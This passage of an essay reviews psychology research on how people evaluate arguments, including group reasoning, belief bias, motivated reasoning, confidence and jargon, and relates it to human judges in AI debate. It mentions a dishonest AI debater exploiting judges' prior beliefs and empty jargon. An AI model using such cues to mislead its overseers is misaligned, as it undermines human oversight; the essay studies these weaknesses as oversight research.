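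Mercier and Sperber say that in transcripts of these discussions most people give up their first answer only once they are convinced that it is wrong, which suggests that they aren't just following whoever seems cleverest. The cleverest member would be an unreliable guide, because general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the puzzle. Company is also unlikely to help just by making people try harder, because paying people for correct answers generally doesn't improve their reasoning. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested the role of argument more directly in large groups. The counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

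In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on Wason's puzzle. Even specialists in psychology underestimated how much discussion would help.

### Arguments without confidence

In a live discussion, the person who is right may also sound surest. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by giving people written arguments with no sign of how confident the writer was.

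In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. A married Linda would be looking at the unmarried Patrick, and an unmarried Linda would have the married Paul looking at her.

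Participants gave an answer and then read an earlier participant's argument against it. In one version, they read an argument for each side. The first experiment used three other puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Its row in the table counts answers, not people.

| | Started wrong and switched to the right answer | Started right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three arithmetic puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
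| Linda puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Linda puzzle, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Linda puzzle, randomly chosen opposing argument | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four rows, good arguments changed 43% of wrong answers, and bad arguments changed no right ones. Confidence made little difference. Among participants who got the Linda puzzle wrong and were given one opposing argument, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a gap small enough to be chance. Nearly all of those who switched could then explain why the new answer was correct.

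This is strong evidence that people can tell these arguments apart, though the zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who has solved such a puzzle has probably already considered and rejected the tempting answer, so an argument for it contains nothing new to them.

The third row is the closest to a debate, because those participants saw a case for each answer. Counting the five who were right from the start, 26 of 55 (47%) ended with the correct answer, which is about what random guessing between the two answers would achieve. The arguments helped a great deal, since only 9% had been right before reading them, but most people who began with the wrong answer still held it after reading a short, complete proof that it was wrong.

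Conversation worked better than reading. In another experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where someone had already solved it, the group adopted that person's answer, even in the four where a member with the wrong answer was the most confident. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had reasonably objected that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. People in a group can say what they don't understand and get a reply, which isn't possible when reading a single written argument. On this evidence, a judge who can question the debaters should do better than one who only reads the transcript.

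### Rejecting one's own argument

People may reject other people's arguments more often than their own because those arguments are worse. A fair comparison requires the same person to assess the same argument twice, once as its author and once as a critic. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) set up this comparison by deceiving their participants.

In the first of two experiments, 237 people worked through five short logic puzzles online. For each puzzle, they chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons. In an invented puzzle of the same type, a shop sells apples among other fruit, and none of its apples are organic. What follows about the shop's fruit? The correct answer is that some of it is not organic, but a hasty reader might conclude that none of it is organic.

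The participants then saw all five puzzles again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and an argument for a different one, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answers. On one puzzle the reminder was false. For example, someone who had answered "none" was told they had answered "some is not", and then read their own argument for "none", presented as another participant's.

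About half the participants (53%) later said they had noticed the switch. Of the 108 who had not, 56% rejected their own argument. That figure alone doesn't show that they had become more critical, because people tend to stick with whatever answer they believe is theirs. But they rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were also responding to the quality of the arguments.

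The second experiment tested whether its 174 participants had been equally discerning when they wrote their arguments. They first gave a quick answer to each puzzle, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Writing the argument did not help them spot their mistakes. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment then made the same switch, and participants who missed it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their own arguments for right answers.

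People were therefore better judges of an argument when they thought it was someone else's, though not especially good ones. If rejecting an argument counts as judging it wrong, these rates give a d′ between 0.6 and 0.7, and about 62% accuracy on an even mixture of right and wrong answers. That is better than the 54% typical of lie detection and close to how the invented judges Ruth and Tom performed. Participants still accepted about a third of their own bad arguments when these were presented as a stranger's.

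*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study in Discover magazine, points out that the people excluded for spotting the trick tended to have done well on the puzzles, so some of the rest may not have been paying attention. Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own words, but it less easily explains why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones in both experiments.

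### When does the truth win?

All of these puzzles have answers that anyone can verify once they hear the explanation. The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied group problem-solving, placed problems on a scale by how verifiable their answers are. The scale runs from demonstrable problems, whose answers people can prove within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic, to matters of judgement or taste.

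Laughlin found that the more demonstrable a problem is, the fewer members need to know the answer before the group adopts it. On clearly demonstrable problems, one member who knows the answer is enough, a pattern he called "truth wins". On somewhat less demonstrable problems, that member needs at least one supporter, and on matters of judgement the majority usually decides.

Whether a problem is demonstrable depends on the people as well as the problem. Laughlin and Ellis wrote in 1986 that group members who are wrong must know enough "to recognize and accept a correct solution", and that the member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In a debate, the judge must meet the first condition and the honest debater the second. An advanced proof may be demonstrable to mathematicians but not to a lay judge, however well the debater explains it.

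Levin and Druyan (1993) studied a case where the first condition fails. They gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which the children had probably never learned, and the children did worse after discussing it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that arguments may have been responsible, because children who lacked the right concept had sensible reasons for the wrong answer. Similarly, on some probability problems that experts have long disputed, laypeople find arguments for the textbook answer no more convincing than arguments against it.

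Groups can fail to adopt a right answer even when checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, since the collector paid €140 and received €160. Many people say €10, reasoning that the collector made €10, lost €10 by buying the stamp back for €10 more than it had sold for, and then made €10 again. Trouche and colleagues gave this problem and two others to groups of French ten-year-olds. On the other two, 14 of the 15 groups where someone had found the right answer adopted it. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and the most confident child often won the argument whether right or wrong.

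The researchers' tentative explanation is that a child can easily prove that €20 is right but struggles to say what is wrong with the argument for €10. If so, an honest debater may need to present a sound proof and also find the flaw in the other side's argument. Otherwise, the judge may be left with two cases that both seem to work.

Adults can also be swayed by confidence. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) asked pairs of people to solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. When people estimate quantities or answer general-knowledge questions, which are harder to settle by argument, they give confident opinions more weight.

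Discussion still helps when correct answers are harder to demonstrate, but much less. Mercier's review includes studies of lie detection, economic and political forecasting, medical diagnosis and judicial decisions in which groups outperformed individuals by no more than about 30%. On the Linda puzzle, discussion nearly tripled the share of correct answers.

Even in formal logic, groups do not always adopt the right answer when one member has it. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) asked 115 Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically from the premises, first alone and then in 24 groups. Accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups. But when only one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it 27% of the time.

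Groups also accepted more arguments of every kind than individuals had, which made them better at recognizing valid arguments but slightly worse at rejecting invalid ones. For invalid arguments with believable conclusions, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%, though this drop could be due to chance.

The yes-or-no format makes the 27% hard to interpret, because a lone member with the right answer may have guessed it and have no proof to offer the others. The Linda experiments avoided this problem by counting an answer as correct only if the person could justify it. Similarly, in a debate with two possible answers, a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge understood the winning argument.

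In a second study, Massolo and Traversi gave 111 students arguments with the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion. Discussion again improved accuracy, from 67% to 77%, but this time "majority wins" described the groups' correct decisions better than "truth wins". The researchers suspect, though they call this speculative, that members argued about abortion instead of logic. 92% of the students were on the same side of the issue.

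### Objections and replies

Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning evolved partly so that listeners would change their minds when they heard good reasons. Many commentators on their 2011 article took them to mean that reasoning is only a tool for winning arguments, with no connection to truth, but they rejected this reading. In *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (2012), the argumentation theorist Santibáñez Yáñez challenged their account. He asked how exchanging arguments leads people towards the truth if speakers make little effort and audiences usually accept any decent argument instead of holding out for the best one.

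Mercier (2012) replied in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* that the improvement comes from people taking turns producing and evaluating arguments. When someone objects to a weak argument, the person who made it has to improve it. He also argued that stubborn listeners aren't necessarily bad at evaluating arguments. People who are committed to a view may reject a challenge without reasoning about it, because they don't want to look inconsistent or often wrong.

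That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can credit reasoning when people accept a good argument and blame something else when people reject one. Why a judge ignores a sound argument makes little practical difference for debate. The evolutionary claim doesn't matter much either. Mercier concedes that the success of groups also fits the traditional view that reasoning evolved to correct individual mistakes, and a judge's skill is equally useful whichever account is right.

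Another objection is that people often fall for fallacies and make elementary mistakes in logic. On average, about 40% of participants fail to conclude "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". Mercier and Sperber answer that such exercises are artificial, because nobody is trying to convince anybody. In more natural settings, they say, people recognise most fallacies and discount them sensibly, for instance giving less weight to an authority with a conflict of interest.

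More recent evidence supports both sides. Deans-Browne and colleagues (2024) found that people rated good arguments above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority. But people also preferred arguments that matched their own beliefs. According to FORRT's online record of replications, this replicated a result from *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, which found that prior beliefs influenced people's ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. Mercier's explanation is that people first evaluate an opposing argument fairly and then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer, but he lists as an open question whether prior beliefs already affect the first step. There is also a large literature on biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's beliefs.

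The theory also relies on persuasion experiments in which strong arguments change more minds than weak ones. Many Labs 3 (2016) repeated one such experiment with 2,365 people, who found strong arguments more compelling, according to FORRT's page on *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. But argument strength explained only about 3% of the variation in their ratings, equivalent to a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. In the original experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard were also better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, but this result did not replicate.

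Most of the experiments involve people who want to find the right answer together, whereas debaters in an AI debate have opposed incentives. Mercier himself says that dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps when people have common incentives but disagree.

One study suggests that people can also learn from rivals. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced group discussion of Wason's puzzle with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. People learned as much from the auctions as from ordinary discussion, and could apply what they learned to new problems. The researchers thought this was because the auctions pooled what different people knew and the payoffs gave participants feedback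 on their decisions. A debate also brings together information from opposing sides, but the judge gets no such feedback when nobody else can answer the question.

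## How far do prior beliefs distort the judging of arguments?

Few people care about the answers to logic puzzles, so the puzzles reveal little about how people judge arguments on questions where they already have a view. Debate judges will often have a view, since even someone who knows almost nothing about a subject may find one answer more plausible before the debate begins. Some debate experiments sort judges by that first guess. Biased assimilation would help whichever debater defended the answer the judge already favored.

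### Two studies of the death penalty

Most later work starts from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm, consistent opinions, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one reporting that the death penalty deters murder and the other reporting the opposite. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither result had the better method overall.

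For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then a fuller description with criticisms of the method. They rated how well the researchers had carried out the study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

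| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study reporting deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Study reporting no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

All four groups preferred the study that agreed with them. Lord and colleagues asked students how their views had changed after reading both studies. Supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. The researchers concluded that mixed evidence makes both sides more extreme.

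The ratings have held up well, but the conclusion about polarization has not. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how far their attitudes had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, but the polarization they observed on capital punishment was also in self-reported change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

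The 1979 experiment also lacked a control group. All 48 students read both studies, so the experiment could not show what effect either would have had alone. The students' reports give a hint. After seeing only the card that reported deterrence, supporters said they had moved 1.3 points towards capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 0.4 points the same way. Their reports diverged once they had read the details and criticisms. In Guess and Coppock's study, however, participants' reports were already diverging after the first card.

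### Belief against logic

Beliefs also affect judgements of logic, where they should not matter at all. Consider two short arguments:

- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly.
- All birds lay eggs. Ducks lay eggs. Therefore, ducks are birds.

The first argument is valid, because its conclusion must be true if both premises are. The second is invalid, although every sentence in it is true. Replacing "ducks" with "turtles" shows the fault, since turtles lay eggs too. Someone who judges an argument by whether its conclusion is true will reject the first and accept the second.

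Psychologists call the distorting effect of prior beliefs on how people judge arguments belief bias. Deans-Browne and Singmann's *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* summarises research finding that people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones imperfectly, and are more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. They also tend to be worse at telling the two apart when the conclusions are believable, perhaps because they check arguments for such conclusions less carefully.

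*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found signs of the same uneven checking in politics. In two experiments, 262 students rated arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from political parties and campaign groups, edited them to similar length and complexity, and repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside. Students with strong opinions, and those who knew most about politics, still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. Students with weak opinions or little political knowledge mostly showed little or no bias.

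A computer secretly timed how long students spent reading each argument. Those with strong opinions or a good knowledge of politics spent four to seven seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, an increase of 25–50%. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they had more to say about opposing arguments, and nearly all of it was critical. In another task, students could choose eight of 16 arguments to read, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable students chose 70–75% of theirs from groups they agreed with.

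A debate removes some of these opportunities for bias. The judge has to hear both sides, and the debater opposing the judge's preferred view raises objections that the judge might never have looked for. But the judge may still examine those objections more harshly than the argument they answer.

### How much does belief outweigh quality?

Taber and Lodge chose arguments that were about equally strong on average, so their experiments cannot show whether people would prefer a bad argument for their own side to a good one for the other. Deans-Browne and Singmann varied both belief and argument quality in *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* (*Cognition*, 2026). Hedrih (2025) describes their three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

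Participants said how true they found eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and then rated an argument about each. Good arguments offered statistics or explained a cause, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In the first experiment, people rated good arguments above bad ones, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Stating a belief might have made people feel they ought to judge by it, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were the same.

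The third experiment included inconsistent arguments, which mixed evidence for a claim with evidence against it. Each topic had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

The factor of three depends on how far apart the beliefs are and how bad the bad arguments are. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed figures for a similar experiment, in which 152 Americans rated claims on a seven-point scale and arguments on a six-point scale. They rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Each extra point of belief in an argument's conclusion added about 0.325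 points to the argument's rating. The six points between "extremely false" and "extremely true" therefore added 1.95 points, about a third more than the largest effect of quality. But the ratings of two people whose beliefs were only two points apart would differ by 0.65 points, less than half the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority.

*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects of both belief and argument quality among 112 people. Ratings differed by 1.2 points across the full range of belief, and good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern outside the United States. In its two experiments, 840 British adults rated identical arguments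 about immigration differently depending on their existing attitudes.

The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how much a judge's prior belief could disadvantage an honest debater. Suppose the honest debater gives a good argument and the dishonest debater appeals to authority, so the honest debater leads by 1.45 points on quality. If the judge leans one step from neutral towards the false answer, the dishonest debater would gain about 0.65 points and still lose. At two steps the gain would be 1.30 points, and the honest debater would barely win. At three steps, the end of the scale, it would be 1.95 points, and the dishonest debater would win. This assumes that people compare two arguments just as they rate each one separately, which the experiment did not test.

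Belief raised or lowered the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so people who agreed with a claim were no worse at telling its good arguments from its bad ones. *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) found in its first experiment that belief did not predict how well people separated sound arguments from unsound ones. For everyday arguments, prior belief seems mainly to cause a response bias, which shifts ratings without making people worse at telling good arguments from bad, whereas for syllogisms it seems to do both. A judge with a response bias can still recognize a better argument, but an honest debater arguing against the judge's belief may need a much better one to win.

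### Motivated reasoning or good sense?

Many psychologists attribute these results to motivated reasoning, meaning that people reason towards the conclusion they want. Taber and Lodge build on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people always have some motive when they reason. They may want an accurate answer, or they may want to defend a particular one. Someone who wants to defend an answer looks for faults only in unwelcome evidence.

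The legal scholar Dan Kahan predicted that people who reason well would also be better at defending what they want to believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective if you only compare 223 with 107, but 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others.

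People who were good with numbers usually got this right. Other participants saw the same figures labeled as crime data from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerical skill helped much more when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so the most skilled liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least skilled. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Kahan links this kind of reasoning to group ties. People share important values with those around them, and their political outlook is a convenient indicator of their group.

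Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand list several in which more capable reasoners differed more along political lines when they evaluated evidence, and one exception, by Lind and colleagues (2018). However, the three researchers dispute what the pattern means. Reversing a study's result changes both whether it suits people's politics and whether it fits everything else they have read and heard about the subject. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), the same researchers argue that this often prevents such experiments from isolating the effect of motivation.

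Someone who cared only about accuracy would also doubt evidence that contradicts a well-supported belief. Suppose Nora is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Felix thinks the chance is 10%. Both assume that any new study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one gets it half the time. A new study then reports that the death penalty does not deter murder.

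If the study is sound, Nora would give this result a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it is unsound, the probability is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. For Felix, the same calculation gives 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. Both reasoned correctly about the same study, but Felix is much more confident that it is sound.

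They also both change their minds in the same direction. Counting both sound and unsound studies, the result had a 30% chance of appearing if the death penalty deters murder and a 70% chance if it doesn't, so each should multiply the odds of deterrence by 3/7. Nora's belief falls from 90% to 79%, and Felix's from 10% to about 5%. If an independent study then reports the opposite, both return to where they started. Perfect reasoners can therefore rate the studies differently here, but they would not polarize.

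Nora could go wrong by using her belief twice. Suppose she marks the unwelcome study down to 26% and the welcome one up to 62%, then treats those figures as independent facts about how much each study should count. Her belief would rise from 90% to about 95%, even though the two studies should cancel out. Researchers cannot detect this mistake from ratings alone, so they also have to measure beliefs before and after people see the evidence.

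In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans to estimate the chance that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew would be correct two times in three. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 60% and sees "TRUE" should end at 75%, because 0.6 × 2/3 is three times 0.4 × 1/3. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers came closer to this standard, and they showed little sign of the stronger party bias that Kahan predicted for them. His prediction could still be true of arguments, because they give a clever person much more to criticise than a one-word signal of known reliability.

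Motivation can affect people's judgments even when their prior knowledge doesn't differ. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created new loyalties by giving people a sham personality test and assigning them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*). Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Across two experiments with 1,411 people, they more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

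The difference between evaluating arguments and making them matters for debate judges. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this difference by changing the order of information. The order should not affect a rational person's conclusion, but someone who learns first which side to favour can read everything afterwards with that side in mind.

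In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants evaluated real American ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians supported a proposal before reading reasons for or against it, and others learned afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, although people did rate reasons that matched their prior opinion as more persuasive. In the second study, participants were told to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people who argued against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%.

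A debate judge is like the first group, which is encouraging, but asking judges to defend a provisional verdict before the debate ends might move them closer to the second. In either case, a judge's prior belief could still influence the verdict, because people can favour an answer they already believe without wanting to defend it.

### Do people refuse to change their minds?

People may criticize evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues describe, Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research lower than other participants did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

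Political scientists once feared that evidence against a belief could strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect. In experiments from the mid-2000s, some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that Iraq had possessed them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect in more than 10,100 people across 52 issues, choosing polarized issues where it seemed most likely to occur. They found no correction that backfired.

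Guess and Coppock reached a similar result with evidence about policy. Unlike Lord and colleagues, they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side. In one experiment, participants watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage and then said what it should be. Adjusted for differences between participants, the results showed that videos supporting a rise increased the preferred wage by $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans. Videos opposing a rise lowered it by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Both groups moved in the same direction, by broadly similar amounts.

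They also applied this design to the death penalty, with materials modelled on those from 1979. On a seven-point scale, each study reporting deterrence raised belief in deterrence by an estimated 0.30 points among liberals and 0.11 among conservatives, though the 0.11 could be due to chance. Each study reporting the opposite lowered it by 0.18 points among liberals and 0.50 among conservatives. Neither group resisted unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. But liberals' opinions on whether to have the death penalty barely moved, so people can accept a factual point without changing their view of the policy.

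Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides of an issue normally respond to the same information by moving in the same direction, usually by a small amount. Conversations with AI systems have even reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, by contrast, politically knowledgeable students became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action after rating arguments from both sides, as measured by a six-item scale given before and after. But these experiments had no control group, so Guess and Coppock's randomized comparisons are better evidence of the effect of the information itself.

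Parallel updating is only partly reassuring for a debate judge, because training depends on the verdict and a judge can move towards the truth without reaching it. Suppose a judge initially gives the true answer a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. The debate then goes in a way that is three times as likely if that answer is true as if it is false. The odds rise to three to four, or a 43% chance, so the judge still picks the wrong side without any bias, and the training signal is as wrong as if bias had caused the error.

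A reliable prior belief would help the judge on most questions, because the more plausible answer is usually right. Prior beliefs do the most harm when the truth is surprising, which is also when advice from a more knowledgeable system would be most valuable. Feedback can correct some misplaced trust. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people at first favoured information from their own political side, but learned to trust credible sources from either side after receiving feedback. They learned less well when they were less sure how reliable the sources were. Debate judges will often lack such feedback.

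## Do length, jargon and speaking order sway judges?

A judge who starts a debate with no view on the question has no belief to defend, but usually knows too little to check much of what the debaters say. Such a judge may rely on surface cues, such as length, jargon or a confident tone, which can sway a verdict without bearing on the truth.

### Two routes to persuasion

Around 1980, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion works in two ways. On the central route, people think the arguments through and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route, they give the arguments little thought and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or looks. People take the central route when they are both willing and able to evaluate the arguments. When they have little at stake or know little about the subject, they rely more on cues.

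Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. All heard a recording arguing that students should have to pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers told half the students that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it was ten years away. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics and other data, and others heard weak ones based on quotations and personal opinion. The researchers attributed the recording either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

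The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam, in standard deviations from the overall mean. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Commission, strong arguments | Commission, weak arguments | School class, strong arguments | School class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

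Among students whom the exam would affect, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the commission's name raised it by only about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised support by about 0.3 and the commission's name by about 0.7. These students were more supportive after reading weak arguments under the commission's name than strong ones under the school's, although with about 18 students in each group, this last difference could be due to chance.

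Strong arguments also made the speaker look more expert. On an 11-point scale, students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The commission's name raised the rating less, from 5.7 to 6.8.

Length is harder to classify than a speaker's credentials, because a longer case may contain more evidence. In Chaiken's (1980) experiment, people who cared about the issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after hearing two, while people who did not care responded to how likable the speaker was. Chaiken took the first result as a sign of careful thought. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a case has many arguments without thinking about them, so they made both versions of their own recording the same length, with eight arguments each. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* also lists the number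 of arguments as a peripheral cue, meaning one that can persuade people without careful thought.

Later research has given the two-route account mixed support. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, where celebrity endorsers mattered more to readers with little interest in the product. But Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World*, used a replication analysis to question whether the account is still relevant to advertising.

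The account also predicts that people who enjoy thinking hard will respond more to the quality of arguments. Many Labs 3 failed to replicate this effect, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu found it after revising the procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then ran the revised version with 1,219 people at nine sites (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). The effect appeared again, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in responses, compared with 17% in the original experiment.

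Judges in debate experiments are probably more motivated than students hearing about a distant exam, since evaluating the arguments is their task and researchers often pay them for right answers. But on a technical question, even a motivated judge may lack the knowledge to assess the arguments and have to rely on cues such as length or jargon.

### Confidence and jargon

Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, had 1,018 people read a restaurant recommendation and found that certainty made it more persuasive, whether or not it came from an expert. The effect was about 0.25 standard deviations in their fullest analysis, which means a person who read the confident version would be more persuaded than a person who read the doubtful one about 57% of the time. The study repeated an experiment behind the theory that experts persuade more by admitting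 doubt and non-experts by sounding sure, because both are unexpected, but it found no such pattern.

Trusting a confident speaker can be sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), pairs of people conferred and then tried to identify a target, such as a suspect's face. Only one partner had strong information about the target, and both earned money if they chose correctly. Most pairs agreed on the right suspect. According to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, confidence was a sign of accuracy in these pairs, even though people differ in how forcefully they normally express themselves. But the partners had a common interest, so neither gained by exaggerating, whereas a dishonest debater has an incentive to sound as sure as the honest one.

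Jargon has more complicated effects. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One explanation of why some sweets give off sparks was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light took the form of electromagnetic waves.

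Adding jargon to circular explanations raised their average satisfaction rating from 2.81 to about 3.5. That was less than half the difference between circular explanations and complete ones in plain language, which scored 4.40 in a separate experiment. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not raise their ratings, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered the ratings.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that readers noticed the gap in a circular explanation when it was written plainly, but when it included jargon, they assumed the jargon filled the gap. Even made-up terms such as "dryholysis" had this effect. The effect shrank after people tried to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation, because they then noticed what was missing.

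In the bridge debate, the dishonest debater might say that "hydraulic scour compromised the abutments", which sounds like a mechanism but adds no evidence that the flood closed the bridge. The honest debater could ask which inspection found scour. If an opponent's question works like the follow-up questions in these experiments, debate should weaken the effect of empty jargon.

Some jargon carries meaning, and readers sometimes dislike it. Huang and Wang (2024) found that jargon made a correction of climate misinformation more effective when readers were asked to focus on accuracy, and less effective without that instruction. If jargon were only a cue for inattentive readers, we would expect the opposite. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025), jargon did not lower a source's perceived expertise, but readers credited communicators who avoided it with more integrity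 and goodwill. Jargon is therefore most clearly a danger when it hides a missing step in an argument.

### Speaking first or last

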